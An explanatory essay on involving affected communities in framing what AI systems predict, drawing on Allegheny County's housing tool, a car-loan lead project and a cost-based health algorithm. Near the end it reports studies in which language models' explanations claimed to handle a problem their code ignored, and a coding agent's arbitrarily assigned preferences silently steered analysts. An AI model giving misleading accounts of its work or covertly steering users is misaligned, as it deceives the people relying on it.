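# Involving affected communities in deciding what problem an AI system should solve

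## What is problem formulation, and what does it mean to take part in it?

Problem formulation is the step that turns a broad goal into a task that a machine-learning system can perform. Such systems use patterns in past records to make predictions about new cases, so somebody has to decide what they should predict. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a bank wants to lend to creditworthy people but has no direct record of creditworthiness. It does have records of missed payments, so it uses a model to predict who is likely to miss one. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe the same kind of substitution in hiring. An employer who wants "good" sales staff may settle for the applicants with the highest predicted sales figures, because sales are easier to measure than a pleasant manner.

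The organisation that commissions a system usually makes these choices with the developers. Participatory AI is the practice of giving people outside the development team a part in designing or governing an AI system. In problem formulation, this means that the people who will live with the results have a say in what the system is for and what it predicts, which gives them more influence than a say in its interface would.

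### A system that ranks applicants for housing

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has far fewer places in long-term housing programmes than homeless people who qualify for them. In 2019 about 800 places became available and more than 2,000 households were assessed, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Since August 2020 the county has ranked applicants with a predictive model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which replaced a long interview with questions about sex, drug use and self-harm.

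The *goal* of a system is what its owner wants to bring about. Here the county wants the scarce places to go to the people who would otherwise suffer the most harm. No database records harm directly, so the department chose four events that its records do contain: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more visits to an emergency room, and another period of homelessness, each within 12 months of the assessment. These are the *target variables*, the quantities that the model learns to predict. Target variables are often also *proxies*, measurable quantities used in place of the ones people care about, as all four are here.

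The *training data* are the past cases the model learns from. The department's methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), describes 18,008 assessments of 13,942 people between January 2016 and June 2024, joined to county records on jail, courts, health care, child welfare, benefits and earlier shelter stays. The developers trained the model only on people who had not later received housing. If they had included people who had, the model might have learned that high-risk people do well, when those people did well because the county housed them.

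A *decision rule* turns the prediction into an action. A separate model predicts each of the four events. The department converts the four results into points, with homelessness counting for half of the total and the other events for a sixth each, and then converts the total into a score from 1 to 10. A vacancy goes to the person or family with the highest score on the relevant list. Staff make the referral, but *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) notes that strict eligibility rules leave them little room to move anyone up or down.

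Most of the important decisions in this account were made before any model existed. Somebody decided to rank people by risk of harm, although the county could have ranked them by time spent waiting or by how much housing would help them. People also chose the events, the 12-month window and the records, and they set the weights of a half and a sixth by judgement rather than with an algorithm.

A change the department made in 2025 shows how much such choices matter. Until then, its housing tool had predicted only three events, none of which was homelessness. The department measures accuracy with AUC, the chance that the model scores a random person who went on to experience an event above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For future homelessness, the old tool's AUC was 0.54, so it could barely predict who would be homeless again. After the department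 retrained the tool on newer data with homelessness as a target, that figure rose to 0.68, while accuracy on jail bookings hardly changed.

The update also reduced the share of women among high scorers. Among single people with the highest score, it fell from 30% to 23%; among families with scores high enough to make housing likely, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. The department attributes this to men's higher risk of further homelessness (38% within a year, against 26% for women) and concludes that the update does not substantially shift the allocation. A mother just below the new cut-off might disagree, and the department could not use the accuracy figures to prove her wrong.

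Passi and Barocas stress that the available data and methods shape the question as much as the goal does, and that practitioners go back and forth between them, so the question isn't simply settled by a committee and then handed to the engineers. Teams can also test a proxy afterwards. The department checked its scores against deaths, which it had not trained the model to predict, and found that people in the top tenth of risk were about twice as likely as the rest to die within a year. This is decent evidence that the proxies track grave harm, but much weaker evidence that they track harms missing from county records, such as exploitation or assault on the street.

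### Fair errors and a fair question

People who ask whether such a system is fair may be asking about its errors or about what it predicts. Statisticians can use the data to check the errors, for example by testing whether, among applicants who will end up in jail within the year, the model gives Black and white applicants high scores equally often. The county had an ethics consultancy, Eticas (2020), review the model before launch, and reports that the review raised few concerns about fairness across groups. The second question is whether a jail booking properly measures a homeless person's need. A model can predict the wrong thing even if its errors are perfectly even across groups, and Passi and Barocas point out that the usual tests will not reveal this, because developers test a model against the same labels they used to train it. The best-known case is an American health-risk algorithm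 that predicted spending instead of need.

In Allegheny, people close to the tool objected to the question it was built to answer. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people, 12 of whom were or had been homeless, about a housing tool. The paper gives the tool a pseudonym, but the description matches the county's. One formerly homeless participant thought that the tool favoured people who cause problems for others over people who suffer quietly. A worker at a non-profit suspected that hospital stays and similar events measure cost to powerful institutions more than harm to people. Adjusting the tool's error rates would not address either complaint.

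Results can differ between groups even when a tool addresses a sound question and its errors are spread evenly across those groups. Cheng and colleagues, one of whom led the tool's development, found that its scores had a similar distribution for Black and white applicants, yet white applicants still entered housing programmes at a higher rate. They attribute the gap partly to a backup questionnaire for people with limited records, which staff used about twice as often for white applicants, and partly to eligibility factors such as veteran status.

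### Users, customers and affected communities

Three groups have a stake in a system like this one, and it is easy to mistake consulting one for consulting another. The *customer* is the body that orders and pays for the system, here the county department, which sought proposals in 2014 and gave the contract to a team of university researchers. The *users* are the people who operate it, here the staff of Allegheny Link, the county's intake service, who run the score while an applicant is on the phone or in the office. The *affected community* is the group whose lives the system changes, whether or not its members use it or anyone consulted them. It includes the applicants, as well as people who sleep outside and never contact the Link, whom the tool affects by giving the available places to others.

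In Allegheny, the tool's users and the applicants had different kinds of roles. Link staff, who use the tool, directly influenced its questions. When the developers built the backup questionnaire, they left out 39 questions that the staff did not want.

### Four modes of participation

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation, from user-centred design to deliberation theory, and uses them to identify four modes of participation that differ in how much participants get to decide.

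To *consult* people is to ask for their views but keep the decision. The county did this in January and February 2020, when it held five focus groups with 29 residents of homeless shelters (*Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups*, 2020). Staff explained the planned tool and asked what might be better or worse about it. Most residents preferred it to the old interview, provided the data were accurate. One said that people go to hospital for various reasons, including to find shelter, so a count of visits may be misleading. County workers later made the same point to Kuo and colleagues. The department promised to monitor data quality and keep testing for bias, but emergency room visits are still a target. Timing may partly explain this, since the department had presented early modelling results to service providers in December 2018, 13 months before the first focus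 group.

To *include* people is to let them deliberate over options someone else has drawn up. The county could easily have done this. Eticas lists four outcomes on which the developers tested early models, including contact with substance-use services, which they dropped from the finished tool. A panel of shelter residents could have debated which of the four best measured harm and recommended one, but it could not have added a fifth.

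When participants *collaborate*, they help create the options. Residents, outreach workers and developers would draft possible targets together before anyone had fixed one. They might arrive at measures of success like those proposed by one of Kuo and colleagues' participants, such as whether people stay housed and find satisfying work. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) call this stage "co-framing" and want it to produce a shared definition of the problem, a first list of risks and a plan for further participation, with a community right of veto along the way. They developed the proposal from four workshops with 20 researchers, practitioners and advocates in Montréal, and have not tried it on a system.

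To *own* the process is to decide both the outcome and the procedure that leads to it. For example, an organisation of people who have been homeless that owned the process would hire the developers, set the question and be free to conclude that the county needs no ranking at all. Some of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed leaned that way, rejecting the idea of prioritising and wanting more housing, or help before people lose their homes. Even an owner would face limits, because federal funding rules require local homelessness systems to use an assessment tool to set priorities, so part of the problem was already fixed before Allegheny County began.

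Grading participation by power is decades older than participatory AI. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes eight rungs, with examples from three American federal programmes: urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are "nonparticipation". Informing, consultation and placation are "tokenism", because citizens may hear and speak but those in power keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are degrees of citizen power. In a partnership, citizens can negotiate and strike bargains; under delegated power and citizen control, they hold most of the seats or run the programme outright. Arnstein objected that participation which leaves power where it was is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and lets officials claim that they considered every side.

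The Allegheny focus groups count as consultation on this ladder, the middle rung of tokenism. Delgado and colleagues built on Arnstein but don't treat higher rungs as always better. They offer their modes as a description and say that ownership is not the right aim for every project, even though most projects they surveyed went little further than consulting. They also ask which decisions are open to participants, a question the ladder leaves out. People can have full control over something as minor as the colour of a button, but they take part in problem formulation only if the goal, the target variable or the decision to build anything is still open when they arrive.

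### Where participatory AI comes from

In computing, this kind of participation goes back to Norway in the early 1970s, when the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give its members more influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, credit that work with leading to a national agreement on the right of unions to take part in decisions about new technology. Projects with other Scandinavian unions followed. Workers feared that automation would replace them or make their jobs less skilled. The projects were based on what Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, call mutual learning, in which designers study how the work is done and workers learn what the technology could do. The method soon spread without its political aims. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022),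 in *Power to the People?*, describe how large American companies adopted participatory design to make better office products at lower cost, which did not require that participants benefit.

Community-based participatory research is established in fields such as education, social work and urban planning. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, traces it back to at least the 1970s and describes its central commitment as giving decisions to the people a project most directly affects. The approach relies on long partnerships and tends to produce small systems for needs that the community itself has identified.

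Participatory technology assessment starts with the general public. Richard Sclove, quoted in *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), defines it as enabling people who are "otherwise minimally represented" to form and express informed judgements on complex topics. It is closely related to deliberative democracy, in which organisers bring together a random sample of the public, balanced by demographic group, to discuss an issue. Young counts deliberative democracy among the sources of participatory AI.

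These traditions disagree about whom to involve because each began as a response to a different problem. The union projects aimed to protect the people who would work with the machines. On a factory floor, the users and the people affected were largely the same, so there was little need to distinguish them. Community researchers objected to outsiders deciding for those who bear the consequences. Deliberative democrats are concerned with legitimacy. They hold that a group deciding on behalf of the public must resemble the public, and that people chosen for their personal stake do not.

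In Allegheny County, one of the three approaches would involve the Link's intake staff, another the people in shelters and tents, and the last a cross-section of county residents, most of whom have never been homeless. Young argues for involving the people most at risk of harm, on the ground that a general sample dilutes their concerns with the opinions of those who have little to lose. That argument is persuasive where the affected people want roughly the same thing. It is harder to apply to housing, because applicants compete for the same places. When the 2025 update shifted priority from women towards men, it favored some affected people over others.

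## How can the choice of problem make a system unfair?

In Allegheny County, a new target changed who was likely to get housing. Passi and Barocas argue that whether a model meets a given standard of fairness often depends on what people design it to predict. They also watched people make that choice. From June to November 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company they call DataVector, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes.

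### A car-loan project changes its question

A DataVector subsidiary, "CarCorp", collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit (scores between 300 and 600) or little credit history. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers, who contacted the borrowers. A project manager wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

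The staff had to define lead quality before anyone could predict it. Some thought it depended on the borrower's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined quality as *financeability*, the likelihood that a dealer could finance the borrower's purchase. Dealers have different approval rules, so the task became matching each borrower to the dealer most likely to approve them.

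CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and they had little reason to. The data scientists concluded that they could not do the matching without that information. The staff then searched their existing data for a substitute for dealers' decisions and settled on credit scores, which matter a great deal in this kind of lending.

Credit scores were scarce too. American law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without the borrower's consent, so the company relied on approximate ranges from business partners, which covered about 10% of leads. The team hoped to predict the range for the other 90%, but the partners drew their ranges differently (one might use 451–500 where another used 476–525), which made them awkward to combine. The business analysts suggested predicting only whether a person's score was above 500, because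 market research and word of mouth suggested that borrowers above that level were much more likely to get a loan.

The model could not reliably separate the many records in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cut-off. The data scientist's best attempts were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. Commercial credit data might have, but he could not tell without buying it, and he found the seller's description unpersuasive. The company halted the project two months later. The data scientist blamed the data, but one of the business analysts blamed the question, because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons the company could not record, such as a divorce or a gambling problem.

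Each step was a reasonable response to an obstacle, but the final question would have led to very different treatment of borrowers than the earlier one. Matching gives almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, while the cut-off gives a person with a score of 490 no chance, even if dealers have lent to similar people before. But Passi and Barocas point out that matching learns from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, whereas a cut-off might send dealers customers they would have overlooked. Someone who mainly wants borrowers to have more chances of a loan might therefore prefer matching, and someone who mainly wants to change dealers' habits might prefer the cut-off.

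Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the system, and that business needs and available data shaped the question much more than anyone's values did. Everyone in the negotiations they describe worked for CarCorp or DataVector, so neither dealers nor borrowers took part. The staff kept trying to work out what the dealers wanted because they were paying customers, but nobody had a commercial reason to consider what a good lead would mean to borrowers. The company never used the model, so the case is evidence of how teams frame problems but provides little evidence of how often borrowers suffer as a result. Passi and Barocas also chose this case because the framing work was especially easy to see, though they observed similar dynamics in several other projects.

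### Three routes from target to unfairness

Passi and Barocas draw on earlier work by Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst to describe three ways a target variable can disadvantage a group.

The target may be *unevenly distributed*, meaning more common in one group than in another. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition counts against them, even if they do the job better in other respects. Even if the company measures lateness perfectly, people can dispute whether punctuality deserves so much weight. The employer might have a sound reason for choosing this target, might have chosen it because it tracks race, or might have overlooked another that would serve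 the business just as well and exclude fewer people. Outsiders may be unable to tell which, because the target seems neutral in all three cases.

The target may also be *unevenly measured*. Nobody has a list of everyone who commits a crime, so developers of policing tools often use arrests instead. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, they will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, and a model trained on those arrests will rate its residents as more dangerous.

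Test scores cannot reveal this error, because the test cases come from the same flawed records. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 residents commit an offence in each of two neighbourhoods, and that the police arrest 16 of these offenders in the first and 8 in the second. A model that predicts every arrest correctly will get a perfect score but rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky as the second, although they are equally risky. Finding the error requires a separate measure of crime, such as a survey of victims.

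Finally, the target may be *unevenly predictable*. Allegheny's housing tool relies on county records, so it has little data on applicants who have just moved to the county. A model that has less useful information about a group tends to make more mistakes about its members, even if the target is sound and equally common in every group. Developers can detect this problem by comparing error rates between groups, if the recorded outcomes are accurate.

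### Cost in place of need

Uneven measurement is the hardest of these problems to notice, and it can do a lot of damage. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each and are equally ill, and a health programme has 30 places for the people who need it most. Members of A get all the care they need, while members of B get half, perhaps because their clinics are far away or they can't take time off work.

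| Severity of illness | People in each group | Cost of the care each person needs | Actual spending per person, group A | Actual spending per person, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Serious | 10 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Moderate | 10 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Mild | 75 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

If the programme ranks people by need, it takes the critical and serious cases from both groups, so each group gets 15 places. If it ranks them by spending, it takes the critical and serious cases from A, then the critical cases from B at $10,000 each, and then the moderate cases from A at $8,000 each. Group A gets 25 places and group B gets 5. Ten moderately ill people from A have displaced ten seriously ill people from B, on whom the health system spent only $6,000 each.

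A more accurate model would not help, because even one that predicted everyone's spending to the dollar would still select these 30 people. Hiding each person's group from the model would not help either, because the bills would not change.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides extra help such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

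Obermeyer and colleagues had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure.

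The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Statisticians call a model *calibrated* when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. An auditor who checked only costs would have found little wrong.

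The trouble was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other possible causes, including transport, job and childcare demands, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system, but do not measure how much each contributed.

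The researchers don't call the developers careless for choosing cost as the target. The programme exists partly to save money, sick people usually cost more, and insurers' records contain costs in a convenient form. Public and non-profit bodies had built similar tools with the same target.

To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way except for what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

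| What the model predicted | Share of all costs that the top 3% accounted for | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to find its most expensive patients could reasonably prefer the cost model, so better statistics alone could not have determined which model to use.

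The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. In it, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure measures the size of the gap, and none of the retrained models produced a share close to 46.5%.

Human review is a common safeguard, but here it repaired much less of the harm than a different target would have. The hospital asked doctors to consider anyone who scored above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each score level, with each level's enrollment rate unchanged, and 29.2% if the same number of places had gone to the people with the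 worst predicted health.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Together they then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the gap, but it doesn't prove that the new target is the right one. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who see doctors less often may still look healthier than they are. The researchers could catch the original error because they had health records to compare with the bills. Nobody knows whether patients would have caught it earlier if the developers had asked them.

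### Looking for the cause

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recommends that developers trace unfair results back to the decisions that produced them. If a model treats a group badly, the team should list the choices that might be responsible, including what the model is trained to predict, then change the most likely one, retrain and check again. The usual alternative is to adjust the model or its outputs until a fairness measure looks acceptable, which can hide the real problem.

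The paper illustrates the drawback of a narrow search with the American lender Upstart. In 2020 the company agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax to have its lending model investigated for possible racial discrimination. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in how often the model selected Black and white applicants. They then looked for a fairer model by trying different combinations of input variables, but did not consider other choices made in developing the model. They found a less discriminatory version, but the search took so long that Upstart had updated its model before they finished.

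Tracing problems to their source is hard even for people with technical training. One of the paper's authors lectured on the subject to 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine-learning class, and then asked them to analyse a system in teams. In the organ transplant team, some students wrote that the model should predict who *should* receive an organ, and others who *would* receive one at a given hospital. A model trained on past transplants can predict only who would receive one. The child welfare team blamed harm to Black communities on the tool's use of just three racial categories, which, according to the paper, could not plausibly have caused it. The students had only half an hour, so professionals with more time might do better. But the paper's survey of fairness research suggests that they would find little help, because most of the work is about statistical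 modelling and very little is about problem formulation.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a scheme for outsiders to grade whether a team has a "deliberate, clear, and well-founded" way of turning a business problem into a technical one, and whether it has incorporated the views of relevant stakeholders. The scheme could expose a team that simply used the most convenient column in its database. It would be less useful for catching a team that followed a careful process and still chose the wrong target, as might have happened with health costs.

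### How teams choose targets now

More recent evidence suggests that CarCorp's way of working is fairly normal. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care in late 2023. Most described starting with the data they had, trying out a target and revising it when something went wrong. They wanted the target to measure what they cared about, but also to be predictable, simple, cheap and easy to use elsewhere.

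Several interviewees had firm cut-offs for accuracy but often compromised on validity, meaning whether the target measured what they wanted it to measure. One used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that interviewees were more flexible about validity because, unlike accuracy, it can't be given as a single number. One interviewee who was modelling complications of diabetes switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was too hard to predict. The aim was only to demonstrate a new method, and the interviewee would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

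Another team wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students. The team predicted each student's school grades from their test scores, and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. This had some support, since the results matched who later stayed in college and graduated. But a student who worked night shifts to support a family might have lower grades than their test scores implied and be more likely to drop out. The team couldn't tell that student from a lazy one by looking at graduation rates, but probably could by talking to the student.

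Data scientists sometimes catch such errors themselves. One interviewee had a model that predicted coeliac disease test results with good accuracy, then realised that doctors had tested only people who already seemed ill. The hospital wanted to use the model on all its general-care patients, so the interviewee dropped the project. The sample of fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks is too limited to show how common this is. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion, including validity, before they start, so that they don't lower their standards as they go.

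Some teams now leave part of this work to AI. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 large language models from OpenAI and Anthropic could handle the way past decisions change the outcomes in the data, the difficulty that made Allegheny's developers leave out people who had received housing. They asked the models to write code for similar problems in child welfare, health care and employment, and checked whether the code would predict what happens to people who get no help.

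Without guidance, the six models the researchers tested in August 2026 never got this right in child welfare or health care, and got it right 20% of the time in employment. Five newer models succeeded in 23% of child welfare attempts, 2% of health care attempts and 78% of employment attempts. The researchers suspect that the employment figures are higher because that dataset is famous and the models' training data probably included discussions of it. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how past decisions had affected the outcomes, the newer models succeeded in 1,345 of 1,350 attempts. So these models can solve the problem, but they do so reliably only if the user already knows it exists.

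Reading the model's explanation is not enough to catch the error. In 57% of the newer models' unguided attempts at the child welfare task, the explanation mentioned the difficulty but the code did not address it. Passing the test would not guarantee a sound target either. The health care task used cost as a stand-in for need, so a model could pass and still repeat the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues had found.

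A trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, suggests that analysts may not notice when an AI system makes a questionable choice. Fifty experienced analysts evaluated a policy with the help of Anthropic's coding agent. Several decisions each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts, who did not know this, chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time on the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the choice of outcome measure, the figure was 92%, according to Zhang and Coston.

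In a study reported by Herdağdelen and colleagues, analysts judged an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. As Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*, they could use crop yield per hectare or yield for each dollar of operating costs. A farmer who is short of land and a farmer who is short of cash could easily disagree about which to use. Both measures were reasonable, so the analysts who followed the AI agent's advice weren't making a mistake. But through that advice, a coin flip had in effect decided what most of them measured, and few seemed aware of the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

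## Why should affected people help to frame the problem?

Nobody at CarCorp asked borrowers what a good lead would be. There are four main arguments for asking them. Borrowers may know things that the staff don't, they may have a right to a say, ignoring them may wrong them as people with knowledge to share, and whoever frames the problem may hold most of the power over the answer. A company could satisfy some of these arguments by interviewing borrowers well, but others would require it to give up some control over the decision.

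### What developers don't know

The argument from knowledge comes from Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, most of whom worked at Google. In outline:

1. Developers choose a target by relying on a theory of what causes what, which they rarely state.
2. They draw that theory from their own lives, and few of them have lived with the problem.
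3. People who have lived with it know about causes that the developers miss.
4. Developers will therefore choose better targets if those people help to frame the problem.

Martin and colleagues illustrate this with the health-risk algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. They argue that its developers assumed sicker patients would have spent more on health care whatever their background, and that nothing else affected spending. The goal also rested on the assumption that extra help for high-risk patients would lower costs across the whole system. Few people would defend the assumption about spending once they saw it written down, and much of the proposal consists of getting teams to write down their assumptions.

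Standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy, gives a more general reason to think that affected people know more. It holds that people in a subordinate position can often see more clearly how a society works than the people it suits. *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the feminist theorist Donna Haraway in calling closeness to harm "a form of expertise". Styles, who founded Measure, an organisation that runs community-led evaluations, reports from a decade of work in education, health care and public safety that the people closest to a harm are often the first to notice it and the last to be believed. This is informed testimony, but Styles did not count cases, so it can't show how often people close to a harm misread it.

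Affected people might often misread the problem, because experiencing a harm is different from knowing its causes. A patient whose doctor never orders a test knows that she didn't get it, but she may not know whether to blame the insurer's rules, a busy clinic or the doctor's prejudice. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues largely accept this in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020). They argue that nobody's theory of a social problem can be complete, whether patient or engineer, because people cannot keep track of all its feedback loops and delays. They propose that both groups state their theories, compare them and build a fuller one together.

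That reply is sensible, but it means participants are now supplying possible causes, which somebody then has to check, and several mistaken theories could combine into one large one. The reply also means that disagreement within a community does little to weaken this argument. If two patients give different reasons for missing appointments, the developers have two things to look into.

### Would Black patients have prevented the health-risk error?

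Martin and colleagues write that the error in the health-risk algorithm could "likely" have been averted if Black people with experience of American health care had taken part in framing the problem on equal terms. They don't test this claim, and nobody can rerun the project to check it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error through a statistical audit without such participation, so participation wasn't necessary to find the error, though it might have been enough to prevent it.

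For that to happen, four things would have had to go right. The developers would have had to explain their target plainly, perhaps by saying that the model would treat people as sick if their care had cost a lot. Somebody would have had to answer that many people they knew went without care they needed, and the developers would have had to take this seriously enough to check it. The company would then have had to give up a convenient target that suited customers who wanted to save money. If each step had an independent 70% chance of success, all four would succeed only about a quarter of the time. Those odds are invented, but the outcome is "likely" only if all four steps are very probable, and Martin and colleagues argue only that patients have the relevant knowledge.

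Many patients could probably have described the trouble of getting to a clinic or taking time off work. They could also have raised the suspicion that the health system spent less on Black patients who were just as ill, but statisticians would have needed the records of thousands of people to measure the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite published research on barriers to care, so a specialist in health inequality might have objected to the target just as quickly as patients.

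In the Allegheny focus groups, a shelter resident questioned the use of the number of hospital visits as a proxy, but the county kept it. This is only one case, but it suggests that the steps after someone raises an objection are harder than raising it.

Patients could have helped most before the company chose cost as its target, when the target would have been easy to change. The developers could also have compared bills with diagnoses then, which would have been more reliable than talking to patients. But someone has to think of making that comparison, and a patient's story might have prompted them to. Patients could still help identify undiagnosed needs that the repaired target misses.

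### A say in decisions that change your life

The democratic argument does not depend on affected people knowing anything special. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, describes the intuition behind it as wanting "a say in decisions that significantly affect my life". Political theorists call this the *all-affected principle*, and trace it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. Applied to problem formulation, the argument is short:

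1. Everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it.
2. The choice of a target variable affects the people whom the system will sort.
3. Those people should therefore be able to influence the choice.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its best-known recent form in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). As *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) restates it, the people making a decision should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This version is useful here because it covers agendas other than the one already set. Suppose Allegheny County asks only how much weight to give jail bookings and hospital stays. People who have waited for years without either have a large stake if the county could rank people by waiting time instead, even though they may seem to have none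 in the question as asked. If organisers choose participants after someone has framed the problem, they may leave out the people whom another framing would have helped.

The drawback of this breadth is that almost everyone has a stake in some possible agenda. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* concludes that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it can't be used to decide who belongs in a group of decision-makers.

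A well-meaning developer who offered to look after people's interests would be acting as their guardian. Goodin regards guardianship as a second best, suited to those who can't act for themselves, such as children who have inherited property. It works only if the guardian knows what is in the person's interests and is willing to act on it, which is why families usually do the job. CarCorp's staff knew little about the borrowers' lives and had no commercial reason to put the borrowers' interests first.

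Some philosophers reject the principle that people affected by a decision should help make it. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, argues that being affected often bears on how people should make a decision, not on who should make it. In a criminal trial, for example, the verdict affects the defendant more than anyone, but the defendant gets a fair hearing and no vote. This argument seems right for decisions about individual applicants, such as who gets the next vacant flat. It is less convincing for the choice of an AI system's target, which is more like writing a law than reaching a verdict, because citizens of a democracy expect a share in making laws.

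But they expect it of governments, and a company might say that it doesn't owe this to its customers' patients. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, explain that Goodin and the political scientist Robert Dahl applied the principle to governments, while most of the other contributors to the book extend it to companies, charities and other organisations. Both versions cover the county's housing tool, but only the wider one covers the commercial health algorithm. Fung and Gray also point out that influence can mean much less than a vote, such as a right to speak, membership of a union that bargains for its members, or just a law that makes decision-makers consider people's interests.

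Even people who accept the principle may think that elected bodies should decide. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation is the wrong way to settle questions that democratic institutions handle better, especially where the state uses force, and that an exercise run by a private company can't replace democratic politics. An elected council answers to the whole county, including the taxpayers who fund the housing, so it has a good claim to set the programme's aim and budget. But it is unlikely to debate whether jail bookings should make up a sixth of a score. If it doesn't, officials and contractors will decide, and the choice is whether to involve the applicants. Experts have a better claim to decide technical details, such as whom to leave out of the training data, but they have no special authority on whether a jail booking is worse than another month in a tent.

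Participants may also prefer unfair rules. Shelter residents could vote to put newcomers to the county at the bottom of the list. Goodin argues that even an ideal democracy would face limits on what it may decide. A panel of residents could work within similar limits, starting with discrimination law. Developers and officials can choose unfair rules too, so this is a reason to limit everyone's choices, not to exclude the people affected.

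The democratic argument also holds when people disagree, since that is why voting exists. But disagreement makes the method of deciding important. Goodin notes that a bare majority is not always the most democratic rule and that requiring a larger one can protect minorities. No voting rule can protect people who are absent, though, and Birhane and colleagues warn that participation tends to miss the worst-off, including those who struggle to read or have no time to attend. They also warn that talk of "community" can hide differences in power. A vote among the residents who turn up may therefore let the best-placed of them decide.

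### Being believed

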